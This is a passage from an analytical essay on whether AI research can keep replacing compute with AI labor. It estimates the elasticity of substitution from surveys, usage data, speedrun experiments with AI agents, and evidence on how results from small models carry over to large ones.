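The last column shows the exchange rate, which is how many units of labor one unit of compute is worth. In the second row, one percent more compute helps as much as 1.5 percent more labor. These teams have ten times as much labor per unit of compute, so one unit of compute is worth 15 units of labor. At the first date, a tenfold increase in labor per unit of compute therefore multiplies the exchange rate by 15, and σ is log 10/log 15, or 0.85. At the second date, the same increase raises the exchange rate from 2 to 90, a factor of 45, and σ is 0.60.

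The gain from raising both inputs by 10 percent also fell between the two dates, from about 10 percent to about 6, perhaps because the teams duplicate more of each other's work. Compute became twice as valuable relative to labor at the usual mix. Neither change affects the factor of 45, so neither can be mistaken for a fall in σ. Because the mixes were the same at both dates, the fall in σ must come from the research itself. To find out whether σ also falls as labor becomes more plentiful, the laboratory would need a group with 100 times as much labor per unit of compute at the same date.

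It is hard to measure these gains precisely enough to detect a change in σ. If σ had stayed at 0.85, the labor gain in the last row would have been 1.5 percent instead of 0.6. If the pace of otherwise identical teams varies with a standard deviation of 30 percent, which seems modest for research, telling those two gains apart at the usual level of confidence would take about 9,000 teams in each group.

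A change in σ is much easier to detect when labor increases by a large factor. In the compute-floor model, a hundredfold increase in labor gives a pace of 6.4, compared with 7.7 if σ stays constant. About 20 teams at each mix could distinguish the two, given the same spread and an otherwise exact forecast. The laboratory would still need teams with more of both inputs to rule out a penalty for working in parallel. But no laboratory can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial.

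A laboratory can run a hundred times as many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues propose AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human labor in these trials. The agents are also closer to the labor that forecasts are about. Unlike people, they can be stored and tested again years later. By running the 2026 agents on the research problems of 2028, and the 2028 agents on those of 2026, a laboratory could find out whether σ had changed because the labor was different or because the problems were.

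Such a trial can include thousands of runs only if each is small. A small task has no full-scale validation run, so it may leave out the part of research where compute is hardest to replace. Scores on small tasks are also erratic. In the results published with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models, the cheaper Terra scored 14.5 percent on a test based on NanoGPT, while the flagship Sol scored 9.7 percent.

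A trial on teams also measures the σ of a team rather than that of a whole laboratory, which can adjust more because it can move chips to where they are most useful. OpenAI reports that when it tightened security around Astra, its most capable model, in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Increased allocation to other models made up about 85 percent of the loss. A team that lost most of its chips might have had to stop work, but the laboratory as a whole kept nearly all of its chips in use. OpenAI did not publish the effect on research output, so the episode can't be used to estimate σ. Still, restrictions imposed for safety reasons are well suited to estimating σ because they don't result from changes in the price of chips or in how research works.

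### Asking the people who run the research

Surveys would be cheaper than any trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with (A) twice the researchers, (B) twice the compute and (C) twice of both. In principle this is enough to find σ. If pace is a CES function raised to the power λ, the answer to C is 2^λ, which gives λ. Raise the answers to A and B to the power 1/λ to remove the penalty for working in parallel, and call the results a and b. Then ρ is the nonzero solution of

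a^ρ + b^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

or zero if ab = 2.

One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's early version guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers might multiply its output by 1.5 and doubling its chips by 1.18, but gave no figure for C, the multiplier from doubling both. If C is 1.77, which is 1.5 times 1.18, σ is exactly 1. If C is 1.9, σ is 0.57. To settle whether AI research has a speed ceiling, a manager would have to distinguish a 77 percent improvement from a 90 percent one in a situation no manager has been in.

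The commenter argued instead that these guesses don't fit Anthropic's spending. A laboratory that gains more from a percentage increase in researchers than from the same percentage increase in chips should spend more on researchers than on chips, but the commenter believed Anthropic was spending more on chips. Either the guesses are wrong or laboratories aren't minimizing costs in the simple way that Whitfill and Wu's method requires. For example, hiring quickly may be costly, or large buyers may get discounts on chips.

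Asking managers about a hundredfold increase in researchers would separate the possibilities better. With α = 0.5, the right answer is 10 if σ is 1 and about 4 if σ is 0.71. But the managers would then be imagining a laboratory quite unlike their own, and even reports on present conditions vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gains from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely an overestimate.

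Asking the same managers every year might be more useful than asking them once. A manager who always overrates new researchers by the same amount will be wrong about the level of σ, but could still notice that an extra hundred agents help less than they used to, especially compared with an extra thousand chips. The answers would still be rough, and only a large fall in σ would show up.

### The hundredfold rise in agents' compute

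Usage figures are the evidence that companies publish most readily. In its GPT‑5.6 announcement, OpenAI reported the 100-fold rise over six months in coding agents' share of its research compute. This rise might look like evidence that σ is above 1, because AI labor was getting cheaper for the work it did, and with σ below 1 its share of compute should have shrunk.

But that reasoning applies to all research labor, and agents are only part of it. Suppose a laboratory spends 40 percent of its research budget on people and 60 percent on compute, and the agents' share of the compute rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. Spending on agents grows 100-fold, but total spending on human and AI labor grows by only 15 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how laboratories divide their spending between agents and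 everything else.

The agents also got better during those six months. If they could do work in July that they couldn't do in January, OpenAI would have wanted more of them even at the same price, whatever σ was, so the identification problem arises here too. It's unclear how much more labor the hundredfold figure represents, because OpenAI says in the same passage that internal use of agentic tokens (the units of text that agents process) grew only about 22-fold. The two figures may cover different groups of staff, or the newer agents may use more computing power per token. OpenAI warns that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

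A more promising measure is the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI, which reached a record in August 2026. If cheap labor is replacing compute, researchers should be getting more experiments out of each chip. But OpenAI notes that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025, and it doesn't give the size of the experiments. If it published the compute used per experiment, readers could tell whether researchers were getting more out of each chip or just had more chips.

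## Checking whether compute-saving research methods run out

One argument for a falling σ is that researchers will run out of methods for getting more out of each chip. Each method can save only part of the compute that a piece of research needs. Laboratories first adopt the methods that save the most compute for the labor they take, so the remaining ones save less or take more labor. AI researchers will soon use up those too, because they are fast and numerous. After that, extra labor will save hardly any compute, so σ will have fallen.

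Most of these steps are plausible. The weak one is the last, because savings also shrink when σ is constant and below 1.

### What each method saves

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies and asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labor. Most expected the running time of experiments to hold research back, but they also named ways to get more out of the same compute.

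The simplest way to save compute is to waste fewer runs, whether to bugs or to confused research questions. This can save at most the share of compute that wasted runs use. One interviewee expected a significant gain from avoiding misguided experiments, but coding errors waste little compute in large runs because researchers usually find them at small scale first. Labs also waste compute by scheduling chips badly, though probably not much. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve, Google's AI system for improving code, recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide compute.

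Early stopping can save more. Suppose nine tenths of a laboratory's compute goes to runs that fail. Stopping each of them a quarter of the way through cuts total compute to about a third, and stopping them an eighth of the way through cuts it to about a fifth. The total can't go below the tenth used by the successful runs. Early results can also mislead, because training usually ends with a phase of smaller and smaller adjustments, and a run may look worse before that phase than after it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that sometimes stopped runs before they reached that phase.

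Researchers already routinely test ideas on small models. The interviewees said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to code them, so cheap labor would allow many more. These experiments stop saving compute when small runs no longer predict the results of large ones.

Better statistics save compute by reducing the number of repeat runs. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, partly because each run starts from a different random seed. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that in 42 of about 100 agent runs, the agents discovered that results vary much less when the seed stays the same. Comparing two recipes on the same seed therefore reveals differences that a comparison on different seeds would miss with the same compute. If sharing a seed cuts the noise to a third, the comparison needs only a ninth as many runs for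 the same precision. But it always needs at least one run of each recipe, so better statistics can't reduce the total below two runs.

It's harder to say how much compute researchers can save by reusing old results. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that AI researchers could read the entire research literature, while another thought past experiments were a poor guide to future ones. In Prime Intellect's runs, a failed idea often became worth trying again once the rest of the recipe had changed, so knowing about old failures saves compute only while those failures still apply. Anthropic's Opus 5 set one of its records by returning to a setting it had already tuned.

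The last method is writing faster code, which is limited by the chip's top speed. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23 percent. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that in one public training contest, which began with heavily optimized code, faster code and better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. Such improvements may have contributed a factor of 2.25 between 2019 and 2024, but that figure is what remains after subtracting other rough estimates, and the true factor could be close to 1.

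Unlike most of the other methods, faster code shifts the whole equal-output curve. Once a programmer has sped up the training code, every later run needs less compute, however few people the laboratory employs. Watching runs, designing experiments and reading old results take new labor for every project, so they replace compute with labor in the ordinary sense. Running out of code to speed up would therefore slow progress without necessarily changing σ. But if every run is already as well designed and closely watched as it can be, more labor can't replace any more compute, and σ is low.

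### Adding up the savings

Suppose a project takes 100 units of compute. The lab doubles the labor on it and halves the compute by wasting fewer runs. It doubles the labor again and halves the compute again with early stopping, then does the same with smaller models. The project now takes 12.5 units of compute and eight times the original labor. A fourth doubling of labor goes into better statistics, which save only 5 percent of the remaining compute and leave 11.9 units.

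The table compares this invented chain with the savings that a CES function with α = 0.5 predicts.

| Doubling of labor | Compute saved in the example | Saved if σ stays at 1 | Saved if σ stays at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| Fourth | 5% | 50% | 15% |

At a constant σ of 0.71, each doubling of labor saves less compute than the one before, and no amount of labor gets compute below about 18 percent of its original level. A laboratory whose savings shrink from 42 to 15 percent therefore has no evidence that σ has changed. The sudden drop in savings from 50 to 5 percent implies that σ has fallen from 1 to about 0.3, because with the last doubling the exchange rate between labor and compute jumps 40-fold while the ratio of labor to compute rises only about threefold.

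If σ is 1 or more today and research will always need some compute, however much labor is added, σ has to fall below 1 at some point. If σ is already below 1, it doesn't have to change. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, leave both possibilities open.

Multiplying the savings also assumes that they don't overlap. If a researcher would have stopped a bad run early anyway, choosing a better experiment saves only the compute that the run would have used before it was stopped. The five interviewees' answers suggest how much this could matter. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they expected AI progress to go about 5 times as fast overall, but about 14 times as fast when they estimated each source of speed-up separately (both figures are geometric means). Forethought converts these into speed-ups of 10 and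 28 for software progress alone. With 900 times the labor, α = 0.5 and no penalty for working in parallel, a speed-up of 10 implies a σ of 0.83 and a speed-up of 28 implies 0.99. The overall estimate therefore implies a speed ceiling of about 30, while the separate estimates imply practically no ceiling.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower part of the tree. A person picks more slowly and can reach all of it. If λ is the share of the apples within the robot's reach, then

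apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only humans can pick.

As long as λ·r_A is greater than r_H, a laboratory should spend on agents first. It should switch to people when another dollar on either would pick the same number of apples, which happens once spending on agents reaches

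x̄_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

With λ = 0.5, r_A = 10 and r_H = 1, this is (ln 9)/10, or about 0.22 units of budget. By then the agents have picked eight ninths of the low apples, or 44 percent of the tree. People would have needed 0.59 units to pick as many. Spending another 0.22 units on agents gets only another 5 percent of the tree. Even with an unlimited budget, agents can pick only half the tree, which people could pick with 0.69 units.

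That is why, in this model, running an agent twice isn't worth twice as much as running it once. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents as of March 2026 could improve well-optimized algorithms by as much as a professional would in about a week. Elsewhere in the note, they estimate about a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

Cunningham and Shetty's model covers agents and humans but not compute, so it has no σ between labor and compute. They list scarce compute for experiments as a bottleneck that the model leaves out. The extension to compute-saving methods below isn't theirs.

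Let λ now be the share of a project's compute that AI researchers could do without if they had enough labor. Suppose each unit of labor removes the same fraction of whatever avoidable compute is left. One unit of progress then takes

k = (1 − λ) + λ·e^(−r·l)

units of compute, where l is the labor used for it and r is how quickly labor finds savings. The unavoidable part, 1 − λ, is a compute floor, like m in the earlier model. Comparing the change in l/k with the change in the exchange rate gives

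σ = 1/(r·l) + λ·e^(−r·l)/k

| Labor per unit of progress (r·l) | σ if λ = 0.5 | σ if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Here σ falls from above 1 to nearly zero as labor grows. Better AI researchers that can reach 90 percent of the savings instead of 50 percent raise the speed ceiling fivefold and keep σ above 1 for longer, but σ still falls about as low once labor is plentiful.

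This result depends on the assumption that labor can remove only some of the compute. If λ is 1, so that enough labor can remove any amount of compute, σ never drops below 1. The remaining questions, which the formula can't settle, are how much compute is unavoidable and whether that amount shrinks as AI researchers improve.

### What agents have found so far

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described leaving an AI agent to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which then trained 11 percent faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

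In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy also estimates that the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall. At that rate, an 11 percent gain takes six to seven weeks, so the agent's two days of work were worthwhile. But most of the improvements were adjustments to settings, and one kind was just a change of random seed. Karpathy said the gains were real but not yet groundbreaking research.

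The nanoGPT speedrun mentioned above provides a longer history. Contestants try to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Cunningham and Shetty report that contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records between May 2024 and April 2026. The gains shrank after the early records, which Jordan (2024) lists in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The first 20 improvements, up to January 2025, brought the time down to about 3 minutes, an average cut of 13 percent each. The next 56 averaged a little over 1 percent each.

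This pattern is what we would expect if researchers make the easiest improvements first. But improvements had not run out when progress stalled in 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. By April 2026, it had fallen another 40 percent. In June 2026, Wang (2026) noted that an automated research system built by the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

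Faster training also lets researchers run more experiments with the same compute. At 1.4 minutes a run, contestants can try 32 ideas in the chip time that one idea took in 2024. A frontier laboratory gets the same benefit only if it doesn't use the speedup to train bigger models.

Plateaus are common when agents work alone. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR compares AI agents with human experts, shows roughly the pattern in the apple-picking model, according to Cunningham and Shetty. The agents improve faster at first but level off, and people given enough time overtake them. RE-Bench appeared in 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how far agents get now. The results also compare agent labor with human labor, so they are better evidence for the apple-picking model than for any claim about compute.

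More recent agents also got stuck in a test by Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and tools. For two weeks in spring 2026, it let Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 runs. In its first session, Claude got down to 3,100 steps but kept stopping, once noting "every marginal lever exhausted". In later sessions, it drew on newly published human ideas and reached 2,930, beating the human baseline of 2,990. When Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, the agents made no progress.

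So Claude had exhausted the ideas it could find by itself, but others remained. Similarly, in the speedrun as a whole, a new idea from one contestant gives the others new things to tune. The apple-picking model fixes the number of apples in advance, so it leaves this out, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge.

### Stronger models reach higher

Prime Intellect later ran the step-counting contest with 18 models and no internet access. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 closed 8 percent of that gap. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent, its Opus 5 closed 54 percent and its Fable 5 closed 82 percent.

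These are each model's best runs, and Fable 5's lasted about eight days, compared with one for GPT‑5.5. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but the better ones got more out of each experiment, for instance by repeating borderline tests instead of discarding the idea. This is good evidence that better labor can make up for less compute. It is much weaker evidence about *more* labor of the same quality, which is what σ measures.

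None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect also says that methods from such a contest may not work for training real models.

Cunningham and Shetty add this kind of improvement to their model by letting the robot grow taller as it picks. Each generation of agents picks everything within reach, and the harvest determines how far the next generation can reach. The process sustains itself if each gain in height brings in enough apples to produce another gain at least as large. If each gain is only 80 percent as large as the one before, the gains add up to five times the first, and then the robot stops growing. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Forethought cites figures from the scenario forecast *AI 2027* that show how much could depend on reach. After allowing for scarce compute, *AI 2027* estimates a speed-up of 5 from AI that matches the best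 human programmers, and 417 from AI that matches the best human researchers.

### Easy ideas at each new scale

The supply of easy ideas in AI research may be less reliable than its history suggests. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that laboratories have kept getting bigger computers, and that some algorithms work only at sizes nobody could try before. Each new scale may have made new easy ideas available. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed, so researchers have to keep looking for ideas at the same scale.

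Davidson expresses the effect through r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. To allow for fixed hardware, he cuts his estimate of r from about 3 to 1.7, using two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of capability fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. The adjustment is rough, since the two measurements could differ for other reasons and image recognition may not resemble today's research.

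New problems seem to come with plenty of easy gains. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train models that make predictions from tables of data. Contestants have already cut the training time from 74 minutes to under one, an 81-fold speed-up. Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun found a 32-fold improvement while using eight chips of the same type throughout. This is some evidence that gains can continue without more hardware, but it is weakened by the fact that many of their ideas came from other projects, some of which had growing amounts of hardware.

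Even if Davidson is right, his argument is mainly about ideas getting harder to find, which would lower r but not necessarily σ. Fixed hardware would lower σ only if working at new scales had also kept providing new ways to replace compute with labor.

In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, r falls while σ stays at 1. The model assumes that software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit and improvement ends. From Forethought's median starting value of 1.2, r drops to 1 after a sixth of these doublings. Progress therefore stops accelerating after software has improved tenfold if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, or about 460-fold if it is 16 away.

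### What is left of the argument

Research methods don't always run out, and σ can stay constant when they do. Several apparent plateaus ended when someone found a new idea or built a better model. Neither the experiments with agents nor METR's NanoGPT test measures σ, because none of them varies labor and compute separately.

The case is much stronger for a narrower claim, which holds the AI researchers' ability, methods and hardware fixed and counts only the savings that need new labor for every project. If some compute is unavoidable, adding more of these researchers eventually saves almost no further compute. If σ starts at 1 or more, it must fall below 1 along the way.

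How soon that happens depends on how quickly more AI researchers use up the savings they can find, and how quickly better ones make new savings possible. The models' results in Prime Intellect's contest suggest that the savings available can grow a lot from one model to another, at least on a small task with quick feedback. For large projects, most of the methods above have limits that greater ability can't remove. A comparison still takes two runs, a chip still has a top speed, and a successful run still has to finish. Making each run smaller has the least obvious limit, so the compute floor depends mostly on how small a useful run can be.

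## Checking whether some findings need runs at full scale

How small a useful run can be depends on whether small models predict how large ones behave. Suppose a new training method works in every small model but fails in a large one. Researchers could not discover this by studying the small runs, so the laboratory has to do a validation run at full scale. Extra labor reduces the compute needed for screening but not the compute needed for that run. Validation then takes a growing share of research compute, and σ falls because labor can replace only the rest.

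The arithmetic behind this argument is hard to dispute, but it's much less clear how often large models behave in ways that people who have studied small ones carefully don't expect.

### What validation costs

Suppose a laboratory spends 90 percent of its research compute on screening experiments and 10 percent on validation runs. AI researchers then get so good at designing and choosing small experiments that screening costs practically nothing. The laboratory can now spend all its research compute on validation, so it validates ten times as many ideas and makes progress ten times as fast. To go any faster, it needs more chips. (Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.)

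The laboratory could also test five changes in one validation run. This would cut validation from 10 percent of the original compute to 2 percent, raising the ceiling on the pace of research from 10 times today's pace to 50 times. The table shows the pace as it approaches that ceiling.

| Compute used for screening | Pace, one change per run | Validation's share | Pace, five changes per run | Validation's share |
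|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 2% |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 53% | 9.1 | 18% |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 92% | 34 | 69% |
| None | 10 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

In the compute-floor model, where validation is the floor, σ is 1 minus half of validation's share of compute. With one change per run, σ starts at 0.95, drops to 0.74 when screening takes a tenth of the compute it takes now, and reaches 0.54 when it takes a hundredth.

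Five changes per run is optimistic, because when a bundle fails, the laboratory may not know which change caused the failure. Suppose one bad change makes the whole run fail, and the laboratory then retests all five separately. If each change has a 99 percent chance of holding up, the laboratory needs about 0.25 runs per change, and the ceiling is 40. At 90 percent, it needs 0.61 runs per change, and the ceiling is 16. At 50 percent, it needs 1.17 runs per change, so testing the changes one at a time would take fewer runs.

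Changes can also interfere with each other even when each one helps on its own. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a set of improvements to language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. Someone who tests changes only as a bundle learns the total gain but not which changes are redundant. However, Gundlach and colleagues found this interference in very small models, so a laboratory with plenty of labor could look for it the same way before paying for a large run. Only the interactions that appear at scale would then remain to be found.

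Better selection saves compute more directly. If three out of four validation runs fail, the laboratory does four runs for each change it adopts. Researchers who could predict the failures would cut validation from 10 percent of the original compute to 2.5 percent and raise the ceiling to 40. They would also make it safer to bundle several changes into one run. With no failures and five changes per run, validation takes 0.5 percent and the ceiling is 200.

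No laboratory has published the share of its research compute that goes to validation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has the nearest figures, which are the shares of research and development compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. The share was roughly 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024, compared with 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclose their spending in stock market filings. The rest went to experiments of all sizes, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research, with no separate figure for validation.

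If each company had rehearsed every final run once at full size, the rehearsals would have taken about 11 percent of the remaining spending at OpenAI, 14 percent at Z.ai and 29 percent at MiniMax. So 10 percent is a reasonable number, but only as an example. Companies may well skip the rehearsal and use the final run for validation, since a new frontier model usually differs from the last one in many ways. Validation would then use no research compute, but a company could validate only as many bundles a year as it trains final models.

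### Improvements that grow with scale

The best evidence that scale matters comes from the same study by Gundlach and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible for this reduction.

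They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern parts one at a time. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, together with others whose size they took from the literature, reduced it by less than 100-fold at small scale.

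They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two trends to the amount of compute in use in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolated saving from all the improvements is 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger models, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

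Cunningham and colleagues summarize these results as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over eleven years, the small-scale rate fits a saving of just under 100-fold. The frontier rate fits the older estimate of 22,000-fold, whereas 3,360-fold works out at 2.1 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues give. The frontier figure is very uncertain. If the difference between the two trends were up to 25 percent larger or smaller, the total saving could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent less effort on scaling LSTMs well than on scaling Transformers.

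Even so, most of this evidence is about how much an algorithm is *worth* to someone with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 makes the model a hundred times more capable, but raising A further does nothing unless T also rises. Research would then stall however the lab split its budget between labor and experiments, so the stall wouldn't mean that σ had fallen.

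Comparing ideas at a single small scale sometimes leads researchers to adopt the wrong one for large runs, and this is what matters for σ. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale. Whitfill and Wu allow in a footnote that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering low-quality text out of training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

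But researchers can compare options at several sizes and follow the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips that were already several generations old. On their fitted trends, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. They couldn't say precisely how large the advantage would be at full scale, but a laboratory choosing between the two only needs to know which is better. However, a laboratory with a thousand unproven ideas doesn't know in advance which comparisons are worth making, as they did.

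The balance between model size and data is a more realistic example, because laboratories got it wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small runs to decide how to split extra compute between a bigger model and more data, and they recommended too little data. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later work traced the error to the small size of the models, uncounted parameters and a badly chosen setting for the start of training. Forethought estimates that following the wrong recipe eventually reduces efficiency by a factor of ten or more at frontier scale. Yet two of the three causes were in the analysis and design of the experiments, where better labor would have helped without any large runs.

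Trends don't always agree, though. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, save about a factor of two in compute in the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues adopt. Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that found a factor of 20 at 10^20 operations, and in both the saving grew with compute. By all three estimates the method is worth using, but they differ so much that they would be little help to a laboratory choosing between it and another method with a fivefold saving.

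Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might look useless or harmful in small models and improve performance only in large ones. Forethought points out that bigger runs make such ideas easier to recognize. In a large run today, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin, whereas in a small run it might lose to a well-tuned LSTM. With hardware fixed, researchers don't get these bigger runs and have to rely more on judgment.

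### Problems and abilities that appear in large models

Large models can also go wrong in ways that small ones don't. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) describes a Google model with 540 billion parameters whose loss suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions during training, which hadn't happened in the smaller versions. The team got past each jump by restarting from a slightly earlier point and skipping some of the data. A lab seems bound to discover this sort of problem only by training a model at full scale.

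A year later, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) reproduced two known kinds of instability in small models by raising the learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each step. The remedies that engineers used in large models also worked in the small ones. In some cases, the researchers could predict an instability before it occurred by tracking how quantities inside the model grew with its size.

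So once a large run has revealed a problem, researchers can often study it with little compute. But they might not have discovered it that way. Wortsman and colleagues already knew which instabilities to look for, and a validation run mainly protects against unexpected ones.

Researchers have argued for longer over whether *abilities* appear suddenly with scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. For example, GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract until they reached 13 billion parameters. If abilities do appear suddenly, a laboratory can't use experiments below the threshold to find out which training method will produce them.

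Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 percent. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90 percent, its score jumps to 59 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements, and small models did better than chance.

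This reply suggests a higher elasticity of substitution, because choosing a better measure is work that labor can do in place of compute. It doesn't cover every case, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found some tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. But a laboratory deciding whether to adopt a new optimizer or architecture usually needs to know whether the change makes the model better, rather than when the model will learn to add. An ability can emerge suddenly without changing how the methods rank.

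This matters most today for reinforcement learning. In its most important current form, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Forethought thinks this method was probably responsible for the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. It also has an obvious reason to depend on scale, since training has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes succeeds. In 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.6 percent chance of doing so.

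Researchers can give small models easier problems, but that tests the method on different problems. Forethought also cites work in which the performance of small models levels off far below that of large ones. It calls all this evidence suggestive and notes that Gundlach and colleagues measured how the savings from better methods change with compute for ordinary training, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

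*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt at prediction so far and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training runs and successfully predicted the later performance of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot, but the researchers could detect this early from the fitted curves. This helps with screening, but predicting a run's later performance from its beginning is much easier than predicting it from a run a thousandth of the size.

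### Results that carried over from small models

The best-known success in applying results from small models to large ones came from mathematics. The best learning rate normally changes as a model gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues showed how to rescale a network so that the best learning rate barely changes with width. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once.

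This is a very pure case of labor replacing compute, because the theory made a whole category of large experiments unnecessary. However, the theory only carries over settings from small models to large ones. A laboratory can't use it to predict whether a new idea that works in a small model will also work in a large one.

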